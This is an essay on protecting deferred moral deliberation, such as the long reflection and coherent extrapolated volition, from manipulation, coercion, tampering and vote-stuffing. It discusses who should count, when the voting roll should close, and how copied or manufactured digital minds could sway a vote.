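# Protecting long moral deliberation from manipulation and vote-stuffing

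## What is being protected, and how it can be rigged

Deferred deliberation covers proposals that leave a later process to decide the values guiding humanity's long-term future, instead of writing them down at the start. In one version, the long reflection, living people spend a long period of safety working out what they value before doing anything irreversible. In the other, value extrapolation, a computer works out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. Both versions give great power to a procedure, and therefore to anyone who can rig it by adding participants, changing minds by unfair means, threatening people or falsifying the data about them.

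### Why leave values for later

The case for waiting begins with past moral error. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which set out the best-known scheme of value extrapolation, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that one need not be very old to remember Black Americans riding in the back of the bus. He wonders which normal practices of his own time later people will see as crimes. In a thought experiment from the AI safety reference site Arbital, on its page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the ancient Greeks control a machine far cleverer than any human and tell it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. A list of values drawn up today could be as bad in ways its drafters cannot see, and if a powerful machine enforced it, no later generation could undo it.

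Yudkowsky also doubts that any list could be complete. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of 245 components, U1(x) + U2(x) + ... + U245(x). A founder who wrote ten commandments and somehow transferred the first ten components without error would still have omitted the other 235, and the result might be a machine that kept everyone safe but took away their liberty. Yudkowsky grants that human psychology does not run on such functions, and uses the sum only to show how much a list could leave out.

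Yudkowsky also has a political reason. He thinks the people who happen to build the first such system have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and he wants to avoid giving people alive now a motive to fight over the starting rules. Groups that would never accept each other's lists might accept a common method for settling the matter.

### The long reflection

The best-known account of the long reflection is in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, a collection of passages from the book with commentary, includes his three-phase plan for humanity: reach existential security, hold the Long Reflection, then achieve humanity's potential. Existential security means that the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term prospects is low and stays low. After reaching it, Ord writes in the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*,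 people can take their time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". In early discussions of the idea, this reflection would last tens of thousands of years.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, has since placed it within a broader concept. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" for an intermediate state of society that is on course for a nearly best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal end-state and steers towards it, and observes that alleged utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards have often looked dystopian to later readers. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes keeping many futures possible, arranging collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time, and enough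 stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. A process open to rigging would lack the last two, even in a safe and prosperous society.

Critics doubt that the phases can be separated so neatly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* records the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions people meant to postpone. If the critics are right, there will be no calm period in which everyone can draft the rules as equals. Some factions would enter the deliberation already holding most of the power, and the protections would have to bind them too.

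### Value extrapolation

Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred believes the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A gives him what he asked for but doesn't help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts.

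Harder questions need a longer chain of the same kind. The machine combines information about Fred, possibly including a complete readout of his brain-state, with information about the world. It then applies a procedure that Yudkowsky calls the dynamic to estimate what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes to be, and had grown up further in the company of other people. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, does this for all of humankind and acts where the results agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would on reflection still want not to be turned into paperclips, so the machine prevents that, but it leaves pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, and its first output could be an instruction to replace CEV with some other arrangement.

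A deliberation among living people has different weak points from a computed one. Living people argue, grow old, have children, hear propaganda and depend on others for their income, and an attacker has the whole period to influence them, but they can also object. Yudkowsky holds that in ordinary life a helper should stop once a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, and he would not trust a politician who claimed to follow someone's volition over that person's own protest.

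In a computed deliberation that check is weak, since the extrapolated Fred may overrule the present one. An attacker needs access to the stored data, the model of each mind or the code, and may need it only once. Fraud is also harder to detect, because whether an output shocks or reassures people is poor evidence of whether it was rigged. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a result to the person it came from, and at long distance the person finds the result incomprehensible. He also expects that something about even a good future would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800.

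The contrast is only partial, because CEV also includes a deliberation. It has to model how people would influence one another as they matured together. Yudkowsky allows that it might exclude some of those influences as not worth modelling, so somebody must still decide which kinds of persuasion count.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Both kinds of process turn many people's values into one result. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) breaks any such process into three design choices: *standing* is who counts, *measurement* is how the process finds out what each of them values, and *aggregation* is how it combines those values into one. A democracy gives standing to eligible voters, measures their values by ballots, and aggregates the ballots by a rule such as first-past-the-post. A market measures values by spending, so people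 with more money count for more. Baum writes about AI systems that would take their ethics from society at large, including CEV, but his examples show that the scheme fits human institutions equally well.

An invented case shows how much hangs on each choice. A hundred adults must decide whether to settle other star systems now or to wait, and 55 want to go while 45 want to wait. With one vote each, they go. Each of the following changes, made alone, reverses the decision:

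- **Standing.** Twenty sixteen-year-olds also get a vote, and 16 of them want to wait. The count becomes 59 for going and 61 for waiting.
- **Measurement.** The process counts what people would think after a year of study, and study would change the minds of six who now want to go. The count becomes 49 to 51.
- **Aggregation.** The process weights votes by strength of feeling, and those who want to wait care twice as much. The totals become 55 and 90.

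Nobody in this example has lied or broken a rule, and a reasonable person could defend any of the four procedures. Baum concludes that a designer can work out which defensible option delivers the outcome he already wanted, then give the respectable argument for it.

### Ways to rig the result

Baum defines manipulation very broadly, as any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the person acting. He sorts such actions by which of the three choices they affect and by whether they work through design, meaning the rules built into the system, or through implementation, meaning what happens when the system applies those rules to actual people. His leading examples make a grid:

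| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| **Standing** | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| **Measurement** | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| **Aggregation** | Gerrymander | None |

People can usually restrict standing to their allies without an openly partisan rule. Baum mentions the principle that only those who meet certain standards of morality should count, which sounds respectable but lets whoever applies it decide who falls short. Standing can also be rigged in implementation, where the written criterion stays the same but the population that meets it changes. The extreme method is killing opponents, and milder ones include telling them the wrong day to vote. An attacker can also enlarge his own side. Baum points out that if software can have standing, this may only require copying it onto new hardware.

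Loaded questions distort the measurement of people's values without changing those values, because the phrasing draws out the answer the designer wants. Leaving options off the form can have a similar effect. Forced assimilation changes the values themselves. If a government puts people through "re-education" before they fill in the questionnaire, the process accurately records values that were installed in them, even if the questionnaire is fair. Disinformation belongs in the same category, and an audit of the questionnaire would not detect either one.

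Gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side, shows that the combining rule alone can rig a result, even when every voter has standing and every ballot is accurate. Suppose 50 voters are divided into five districts of ten, with 30 favouring option A and 20 favouring option B. If the mapmaker puts six B supporters in each of three districts and one in each of the other two, B wins three of the five districts with 40% of the votes.

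The remaining cell is empty because Baum counts any tampering with the tally as a change of design, even if a hacker does it on the day of the count. Once the combining rule and the inputs are settled, they determine the result, so nobody can alter it at that stage without altering the rule in use. The tally still needs guarding for as long as it runs, so a drafter should not take the empty cell to mean that this stage is safe.

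Attackers don't need an official role to rig the process. Baum notes that outsiders who break into the system can add, delete or alter votes, or change how the system tabulates them, and so can interfere with all three design choices. They can also deceive the authorised designers, a tactic security specialists call social engineering. If the system uses machine learning to identify who has standing or what they value, attackers may be able to cause errors with doctored inputs, without changing the code.

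### Why the stakes raise the incentive to cheat

Baum expects more powerful systems to attract more aggressive manipulation. The prize is unusually large in deferred deliberation because the result may be permanent. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill writes of decisions that could set the course of the future indefinitely.

Suppose that attempting to cheat means giving up something the cheat values as much as one year of control over the outcome. If success brings four years of control, as in an ordinary election, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than one in four. If success brings a million years, any chance better than one in a million is enough. A cheat who cares less about the distant future needs better odds. At a discount of 1% a year, even endless control is worth only about as much as a hundred undiscounted years, so the threshold rises to about one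 in a hundred. That is still far below one in four, and people prepared to cheat over humanity's final values are perhaps the least likely to discount the distant future.

A permanent outcome also removes much of what deters cheating elsewhere. A party that steals an election may face exposure, prosecution and another election. If the deliberation ends in an irreversible decision, exposing the cheating afterwards cannot undo it, and the winner may control the courts.

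Yudkowsky hoped to design this motive away. He imagines extremist programmers who sincerely fear getting things wrong, and asks what general advice they would give an enemy in the same position. Since they would not expect him to accept their holy book, they might tell him to distrust his present self, extrapolate a wiser one, and include the whole world in the calculation, which both sides could do. The argument has some force among people who doubt themselves, but none against Dennis, another of his characters, who thinks he should own the world outright. Yudkowsky replies that no third party would advise anyone to listen to Dennis. That is true, but Dennis does not need anyone's support if he can tamper with the data. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether the remaining, cautious projects would have anything to fight over if people like Dennis were out of the way.

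### Two kinds of fixed rule

A *procedural floor* is a fixed rule about how the deliberation runs, which participants may not override while it is running. One example is a closed roll, which lists those with standing as of a stated date so that later arrivals do not change the count. A *content floor* is a fixed rule about the outcome, such as a ban on torture, that holds whatever the deliberation concludes.

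A content floor can be thin, like a ban on torture, which rules out only a small part of the possible futures. Baum describes a much thicker one, a hybrid in which an AI system mainly maximises total experienced well-being and follows society's aggregate values wherever doing so does not significantly reduce that total. Content floors limit the damage even if someone has rigged everything else, but they also make the drafters' own ethics permanent, which was the original reason for not writing a list. If the Greeks in the thought experiment had added a content floor, it might well have protected glory in battle.

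Procedural floors can make mistakes just as permanent, even though they look more modest. Yudkowsky raises this problem with a rival scheme that would give each person their own extrapolated wish from the start. No individual's wish could then redesign the rules for how wishes interact, so any error the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He argues that we can move from a collective process to an individual one, but not back. This is why the definition makes a procedural floor binding only while the deliberation runs, and lets the deliberation's conclusion abolish the rule.

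Procedural floors have four kinds of interference to keep out:

- **Vote-stuffing** is adding participants, real or fake, in order to move the aggregate.
- **Manipulation**, in a narrower sense than Baum's, is influence that changes someone's view by a route other than giving them reasons they can assess. Baum's definition also takes in ethics teaching and honest argument, which he wants to encourage, and a rule against those would stop the deliberation altogether.
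- **Coercion** is changing what someone says or does by threat, or by control over what they depend on. An employer who refuses time off on election day is a mild case.
- **Tampering** is altering the records, the software or the data about people's minds.

A secret ballot may let a coerced person express the view they still hold, but it doesn't help against manipulation, because a manipulated person sincerely holds the new view and will vote for it. Neither kind of interference can be detected from the list of participants, and tampering can also succeed without influencing anyone.

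These protections have to be in place before the process starts, because once someone has rigged it, the participants will not vote to repair it. If a group of 100 has no rule on admission and one member brings in 101 loyal newcomers, a later proposal to expel them will get at most 100 votes, with 101 against. Baum also argues that the standard for telling good influence from bad cannot come from the process it is meant to protect.

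He nonetheless recommends that developers and governments stay flexible, watching the technology and adding safeguards if the need arises. That is sensible for the research systems he has in mind, which have little effect on the world. It suits a single, possibly final decision much less well, because the first clear sign that safeguards were needed might be a stolen result.

Drafting rules early also makes them easier to agree on. Arbital gives the example of two physicists, one of whom believes that the electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would let the other program his figure into a machine, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither. They could still agree to have the machine weigh the evidence by sound statistical methods, and would find this easier before it had produced an answer. The same holds for rules about values, but only while the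 factions cannot predict whom a rule will favour. Baum observes that the American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia already match their political interests, as they did earlier for Alaska and Hawaii.

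## Deciding who counts and when the list closes

Before a deferred deliberation can decide anything, someone has to list the people whose values count. Those people cannot choose the list by vote, because a vote already requires a list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, mentions a local referendum on Stockholm's congestion tax in which only residents of Stockholm could vote, although many of the people the tax affected most may have lived just outside the city.

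Another vote on who should vote would not have settled the matter. If the commuters' votes could tip the result against the tax, residents who wanted the tax would have a reason to vote against admitting them. If the commuters also took part in that vote, someone would already have decided to admit them.

### The boundary problem

Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives a harder case from Northern Ireland, where a treaty might need the approval of voters in Northern Ireland alone, in the whole United Kingdom, or in the Irish Republic too. Sincere democrats could disagree about which. An old-style unionist would accept a referendum within the United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would regard the United Kingdom's borders as a kind of international gerrymandering.

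The political theorist F. G. Whelan, whom Arrhenius quotes, concluded that democracy cannot determine its own membership. If the people affected by a decision should make it, someone must first decide who is affected, but that decision needs its own electorate, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that working out who is affected requires a theory of people's interests and an analysis of what each policy would do to them, not a vote. Similarly, utilitarians, who judge actions by the well-being they produce, do not choose a definition of well-being by asking which one would produce the most of it. Arrhenius adds in a footnote that the regress would stop anyway once everybody had a vote.

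The reply is philosophically sound but gives little help to someone drafting the rules. People disagree about interests as much as about values, and someone has to write the list of who counts before they finish arguing. The word "everybody" also hides the dispute, because it might include infants, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. Baum concludes that the designers must themselves decide who has standing, since what society values depends on who is in it.

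Limiting what a deliberation can decide might lower the stakes of choosing who takes part. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, treats membership as one of three variables to settle together. The *constituency* is the group that decides, the *domain* is where and to whom its decisions apply, and the *scope* is the set of issues on its agenda. A deliberation that may decide humanity's whole future has an enormous domain and scope, so almost any being has some claim to a say. If its charter let it decide only whether to lift a ban on settling other star systems, fewer beings would have grounds to object to being excluded.

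### Affected by the result, or subject to it

One of the two principles that dominate the literature on who should have a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. Arrhenius observes that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but the hair spray its teachers use becomes their business if it destroys the ozone layer. He also imagines the United States holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. If only Americans vote, they could choose a site where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico, and the vote would still fully satisfy the rule that each state's residents decide for that state.

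The principle has a circularity of its own, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) avoids this by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda, a position he also took in his 2007 paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. That covers nearly everyone alive for nearly every decision, so he arrives at a single worldwide electorate. He sees no harm in including people whom a particular decision doesn't affect, because he reasons that if people vote on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference.

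Goodin admits that this reassurance fails when outsiders do not vote at random. They won't vote at random in a deliberation about values, because people vote for what they believe is right and can hold firm views even about a galaxy they will never see. Including too many people can therefore change the result, just as leaving people out can, which is why vote-stuffing works.

The all-subjected principle gives a vote to the people the laws bind. Arrhenius finds this too narrow. Swedish law on nuclear plants does not bind the Danes, but some of those plants are just across the water from Copenhagen, so the Danes would reasonably like a say in how Sweden maintains them. He also wonders whether spending a week in South Africa every year, under South African law, should entitle him to vote there. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, build the most credible version of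 the principle they can and still find serious difficulties in it. They suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

The two principles hardly differ for living humans, since a permanent settlement of humanity's future would both affect and bind everyone. They do differ for animals. A chicken can suffer under a law, but on Goodin's account the law doesn't bind it, because chickens aren't given commands or held to account for their conduct.

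People who value democracy because it tends to find right answers have a reason to select voters by competence. Arrhenius cites Condorcet's theorem that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to about 2%. But in a process meant to discover which values are right, nobody can score a competence test without already knowing the answers, and whoever wrote the test could choose the winners.

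### Membership of the extrapolation base

Yudkowsky would extrapolate all living humans and no one else. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, if animals ought to have a say, the extrapolated humans will realise this and give them one, but including animals from the start could make an error permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things, such as to become god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals. Third, people who care about animals can use some of their own influence to protect them, and those who don't care could fairly object if the programmers gave the other side extra votes.

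Yudkowsky concedes that the first two reasons would also justify the builders in leaving out the rest of humanity. The builders could say that their own extrapolated selves would include everyone else if that were right, and that strangers might turn out to have horrifying preferences. Only the appeal to fairness distinguishes other people from animals, and it rests largely on power. Other people, unlike animals, can sponsor the project, permit it, or take offence at a grab for control. He treats the dead and intelligent species elsewhere in the universe the same way as animals. A dead physicist such as Leo Szilard cannot object to being left out, and the living can always decide to add him.

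He nonetheless includes small children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients medicine could still revive. None of them has any power to object either. He reasons that they will live in the resulting future, that their relatives might take offence, that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and that the boundary stays simple. Several of these reasons also apply to animals, so his line between powerless humans and powerless animals depends heavily on its simplicity.

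He calls "everyone now alive" a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without bargaining because it stands out. A commenter on Arbital denies that it stands out. In the comment, Alice wants equal weight for every living person, Bob for every creature that a machine could plausibly extrapolate, and Dennis for every human who has ever lived. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants future generations to count. The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent a fight, the natural weighting would give each person enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal votes would give the people best placed to obstruct the project a reason to defect. An investor who controls a thousandth of the project today would control only about one eight-billionth.

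The commenter is right that none of these weightings is neutral, but they differ greatly in how easily someone can create extra weight under them. Carol's rule rewards anyone who seizes wealth or office before the count, and Bob's and Evelyn's reward creating creatures and descendants. Dennis's list is the hardest to stuff because nobody can add to the people of the past, but there is almost no usable data about most of them. Alice's rule is a reasonable compromise on this test, provided that the list of living people stops growing.

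Yudkowsky also considers what the builders should do if they fear the majority. In his scenario, 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. He suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately, weighted by contribution, and letting them accept or reject the result for all of humanity, but not amend it. If they reject it, the machine repeats the calculation without those parts of people's extrapolated minds that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. If they reject the new result too, the system shuts down. This could protect artificial people who have no votes, but it gives the builders a veto and discards participants' views on moral grounds.

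### Votes for animals and digital minds

Supporters of an alternative, sentientist CEV, would extrapolate the volition of every being with a non-negligible chance of having good or bad experiences, including animals and any digital minds. They ask how we would regard a machine that extrapolated the volition of only men, or of only the chief executive of the company that built it. Even if women were assured that men would come to care about them on reflection, they would have no recourse if this proved false. Animals have more reason for distrust, given what humans do to them in factory farms. Digital minds could suffer on a vast scale, since copying them may take few resources and people might not recognise their distress.

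New beings would gain standing once they exist. The supporters would have the machine consult only beings that already exist, because a machine that had to satisfy whoever existed after it acted could create a huge number of easily pleased minds and satisfy those. The existing beings would know that any minds they chose to create would later have a say. This rule stops the machine from picking its own electorate, but it doesn't stop a company from creating minds before the machine starts. Humans could also become a small minority without anyone trying to manipulate the vote. If 8 billion humans and 80 billion other beings had equal votes, humans would hold one vote in eleven.

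The main reply is that a being can have protection without having a vote, as young children do now. *Defining the demos* (2012) supports this by arguing that democracy concerns the agency of the people, so only agents can have a vote, and many beings with interests are not agents. The focus then shifts from who belongs to the group to what the group may do. A deferred deliberation could apply this by ruling out decisions that are cruel to any sentient being, whoever is on the voting roll.

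Supporters of the wider base can answer that humans might weaken any protection they write, whereas a vote gives its holder some power to resist. For most animals, however, that power would be largely fictional. A squirrel cannot join a debate, so someone would have to define what it would want if it knew more and thought faster, and whoever wrote the definition would in effect cast its vote. A ban on cruelty is easier to inspect than billions of votes that depend on how someone chose to model animals' wishes. This objection is much weaker for digital minds that can argue for themselves, and denying them a vote looks more like the past exclusion of women from voting. The proposal's supporters accept that pressing for it might provoke a backlash, and they worry that a slightly faulty version might create many digital minds and then misjudge their suffering.

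### When the roll closes

Drafters who agree on which kinds of beings should count must still choose when to count them. In Baum's example, country C1 puts its resources into AI research and country C2 puts its resources into weapons. C1 builds a very powerful system first and, to be fair, gives standing to all current humans. C2 then kills everyone in C1, and the system follows the values of C2's people. Baum points out that the killing is neutral by the test of who has standing, because the dead no longer count.

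Suppose that C1 has 60 million people, C2 has 40 million, and each country supports its own values as a bloc. C2 need not kill everyone, since killing just over 20 million would give it a majority. If the roll closed before the attack and the dead keep their weight, C1's values still have 60% of the total even after C2 has killed all 60 million. The date and the treatment of the dead each remove a different motive:

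| Who is on the roll | Does killing opponents pay? | Does creating supporters pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive when the process runs | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone alive on an announced future date, including those who die after it | Until the date | Until the date |
| Everyone alive on a past date, except those who have since died | Yes | No |
| Everyone alive on a past date, including those who have since died | Not if usable records survive | No |

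The condition about records is hard to meet. The dead can influence a value extrapolation only through data about their minds, so C2 would have a reason to destroy that data too. If a side with *a* members dies and usable records survive for a share *r* of them, it outvotes a side with *b* survivors only when *r* × *a* is greater than *b*. In the example, records must survive for more than two-thirds of C1's dead. If the split were 51 to 49, the share would have to exceed 96%. A drafter could treat the surviving records as a sample of the whole group, so that a modest number stored safely abroad would be enough, but someone would then have to define the groups.

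Closing the roll also does not remove other motives for killing. C2 might attack to capture the machine, or to silence people who would have persuaded others. It might also misjudge the danger to itself. Baum notes that governments contemplated nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker too.

Setting the cutoff date in the past also doesn't undo killings that came before it. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, they would form a much larger share of humanity, and that aggregate values might then give more weight to nonhumans and future generations. A list of people alive today leaves the effects of that violence uncorrected. Correcting for them would mean estimating the values of people who died centuries ago or giving extra weight to their descendants, and either choice would lead to a new dispute about weights.

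Announcing the closing date in advance encourages groups to compete to raise their share of the population before then. Baum notes that Israel has long had a fertility policy aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority, and that many countries have forcibly sterilised groups whose numbers they wanted to limit. Suppose two communities each have 50 million members and the list closes in 20 years. If one grows by 1% a year and the other, with generous payments to parents, grows by 3%, they will have about 61 million and 90 million members when it closes. The faster-growing community's share of the list will have risen from half to about 60%. If software minds counted, their makers could shift the shares in far less time.

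A past date avoids the race, but drafters already know how many people lived in each region and could pick a date that favors their own. Suppose that region A had 60 million people in 2000 and 55 million in 2025, while region B grew from 40 million to 65 million. Closing the list in 2000 would give A 60% of the roll, while closing it in 2025 would give B 54%. Drafters from either region could find a respectable argument for the year they prefer. The best remedy is probably a general rule that leaves them little choice, such as midnight before the first draft became public. If they still disagreed, they could draw the date by lot from the preceding year or two, since populations change little in that time.

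### People the closed roll leaves out

Closing the roll excludes more people the longer the deliberation lasts. A value extrapolation that runs for a year after the roll closes leaves out the children born in that year. In a long reflection of 10,000 years, everyone on the roll would be dead within about 120 years, unless people came to live much longer. For the rest of the period, almost 99% of it, none of the people deliberating would have a vote.

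A long reflection therefore needs a way to pass standing to later generations. It could fix the total number of votes and let people inherit them. A couple with two votes and four children would leave each child half a vote, while a couple with one child would leave that child two. No family could gain votes by having more children, but people living under the same result would have unequal votes, and the rules would need to cover the votes of people who die childless.

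No rule can give a vote to people who do not yet exist, whom Goodin calls "ontologically disenfranchised". Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, argues that their exclusion need not breach the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect people who live several generations after us. The non-identity problem in population ethics supports a similar conclusion. Our choices help to determine who is born, so it is hard to say that a choice made any of those people worse off. Even if that is right, it does little to justify excluding people born during the deliberation, who will have to live with the result.

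Trustees could represent them. According to Goodin, a guardian for someone who cannot act for themselves, such as an underage heir, must know what is in that person's interests and be willing to act on it even when the guardian's own interests differ. We usually look for both qualities in someone close to the person. Parents fill this role tolerably well for children, but the party closest to a digital mind may be the company that made it, which knows it best and may also profit from its work.

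Later admission would let newcomers speak for themselves, but existing members have a reason to keep them out. In a body of 100, admitting 25 people cuts each member's share from 1% to 0.8%. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) illustrates this with Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Before it passed, the *Poor Man's Guardian* trusted that those who gained the vote would help others gain it, but the newly enfranchised middle class was in no hurry to do so. Members who owned digital minds would have even more to lose by admitting them. An automatic rule, such as admission at eighteen, means members don't decide whom to admit, but it restarts the race to create supporters.

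A reserved share limits what anyone can gain from that race. Suppose that 8 billion people on the roll hold 80% of the total weight and everyone who comes later divides the other 20%. Each of 2 billion newcomers would have the same weight as an original member, but each of 200 billion would have a hundredth of it. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby) discusses several ways of weighting votes, including in proportion to how much the decision affects each person. By that criterion, newcomers should often have more weight than the original members, since they may live with the result for longer, but a fixed share can give them far less.

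The cap does not remove the incentive to create supporters. Someone who created nine-tenths of the newcomers would control 18% of the total vote and would need only a little over 40% of the original roll to win, instead of half. If trustees cast the reserved share as a single block, adding newcomers would gain nothing, but this would work only if neither the members nor the makers of digital minds could choose the trustees.

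## Copies and minds made to win a vote

A group of humans can't quickly gain voters by having children, because pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes many years to reach voting age. Digital minds could be created without either delay. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

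A *manufactured mind* is a copied or newly designed mind whose creator could predict and choose what it would support. Deciding what to do about its vote is much harder than dealing with a false account. Officials who find a false account can delete it because it represents nobody, but a manufactured mind may have experiences and interests of its own.

### From 400 votes to 601

Suppose 1,000 people must decide whether to settle other star systems now, and 600 want to wait while 400 want to go. Vera, one of the 400, is a person whose mind runs as software. She makes 201 copies of herself, each with her memories and convictions, and each claims a vote. Her side now wins 601 to 600, although nobody has changed their mind and every voter is sincere. If the copies can also copy themselves, eight rounds of doubling are enough.

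Swinging a worldwide vote would take far more copies, but that many might exist. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050, though the estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If 8 billion people split 51 to 49, the margin is 160 million votes. A group that had made most of those digital minds could overturn the result with their votes.

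Drafters could respond with any of several rules. The table shows the vote count under each rule if Vera copies herself 201 times and if she instead designs 201 new minds that agree with her. Votes for waiting are listed first.

| Rule | 201 copies | 201 designed supporters |
|---|---|---|
| One mind, one vote | 600 to 601 | 600 to 601 |
| Ban on making minds, obeyed | 600 to 400 | 600 to 400 |
| Ban on making minds, broken, with no rule about votes | 600 to 601 | 600 to 601 |
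| No vote for minds made after the closing date | 600 to 400 | 600 to 400 |
| Divided vote: a person and all their copies share one vote | 600 to 400 | 600 to 601 |
| New minds vote after a waiting period | 600 to 601 once it ends | 600 to 601 once it ends |
| A new mind's vote comes out of its sponsor's | 600 to 400 | 600 to 400 |
| One permit per member to make a mind, not for sale | 600 to 401 | 600 to 401 |

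### Banning new minds or refusing them a vote

A ban on making minds during the deliberation works only if it is enforced, and Vera could make her copies in secret on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house minds, including privately owned machines. To protect privacy, they suggest an inspector that is itself a digital mind and discards its memories after reporting whether it found a crime. Its code could be open so that everyone could check it.

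Even good enforcement may come too late. If the police find 201 illegal copies after the count, Vera pays a fine and her side keeps its victory. The ban therefore needs a second rule about the votes of illegally made minds, and that rule would have protected the count even without the ban.

The ban would also restrict people who have no intention of manipulating the vote. *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion started by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is about how democracy should work once people can run as software and copy themselves. One participant points out that anyone rich enough to run copies would probably find them very useful. A ban would deny people that benefit and stop digital people from having digital children. If it also covered human babies, a reflection lasting thousands of years would run out of people.

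A less drastic rule lets people make as many minds as they like but gives no vote to any created after the roll closed. If the closing date is announced in advance, Vera's best response is to copy herself before it, so a past date works better. The rule is harder to apply to copies than to babies. All 202 Veras remember registering to vote, but the roll has only one entry in her name. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, remark that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same person. If a machine split one running program into two identical ones, nothing about either would mark it as the original. The charter still has to specify who may use Vera's entry.

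Value extrapolation has the same gap. A machine that works out what each person on the roll would want on reflection might find 202 records with an equal claim to be Vera's. Someone must decide whether it should count them once or 202 times.

### One vote for all the copies

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would amend their constitutions so that contests were not decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible amendment is the *divided vote*, under which a person and all copies of that person share one vote. If the 202 Veras split her one vote equally, each holds 1/202 of a vote, and her side gains no votes from the copying.

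In *After Alignment*, an online dialogue about ethics for a society with advanced AI, Roger Dearnaley and Seth Herd disagree about a version of this rule. Dearnaley proposes one vote per original human body, shared among that person's copies. He intends this to discourage copying, and says that people who dislike splitting their vote should not copy themselves. Herd objects that two uploads (human minds transferred to software) who have lived apart for a thousand years are clearly no longer the same person. Dearnaley accepts that this is a real problem and calls his proposal a band-aid.

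Drafters must also decide how the copies cast their vote. In *Superintelligence 18*, another online discussion, a participant proposes that the law treat a "family" of 30,000 copies as a single individual with one vote. The law would not interfere in how the family governed itself, even if one copy ruled the rest. Suppose that 80 of the 202 Veras come to favour waiting. If each casts her own fraction, waiting receives about 0.4 of a vote and going about 0.6. If the family votes as a block, either the majority gives the whole vote to going or the first Vera decides alone. Fractions are better for a deliberation, because a copy who changes her mind can change her share of the vote without anyone's permission.

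Dividing a person's vote among their copies also gives criminals a reason to copy other people. Suppose that a thief takes the file of someone in the majority, makes 201 copies, and alters them to favour going. If the vote is divided equally, the thief controls 201/202 of the victim's vote. Doing this to 101 victims would reverse the decision, by about 500.5 votes to 499.5. The rule should therefore divide a person's vote only among copies that the person agreed to make. That protects the victim but leaves the stolen copies with no vote, even though they have committed no crime.

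### Whether identical copies count separately

A defender of the divided vote might say that 202 identical Veras amount to one person in 202 places, so one vote is exactly their due. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, offers a thought experiment that gives this some support. You learn that you and all other humans live in a computer simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different places. The copies never interact, and they stay in step because they have the same code and the same inputs. The organisation that runs them is short of money, and you must choose between two options:

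- **A:** shut down 99 copies and keep one running for certain.
- **B:** take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

On average one copy survives either way, since 1% of 100 is one, so someone who gives every copy full and separate value should be indifferent between the options. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. His explanation is that extra identical copies add little value so long as one survives. He doesn't claim to have a theory behind this, and says some of his own ideas conflict with it.

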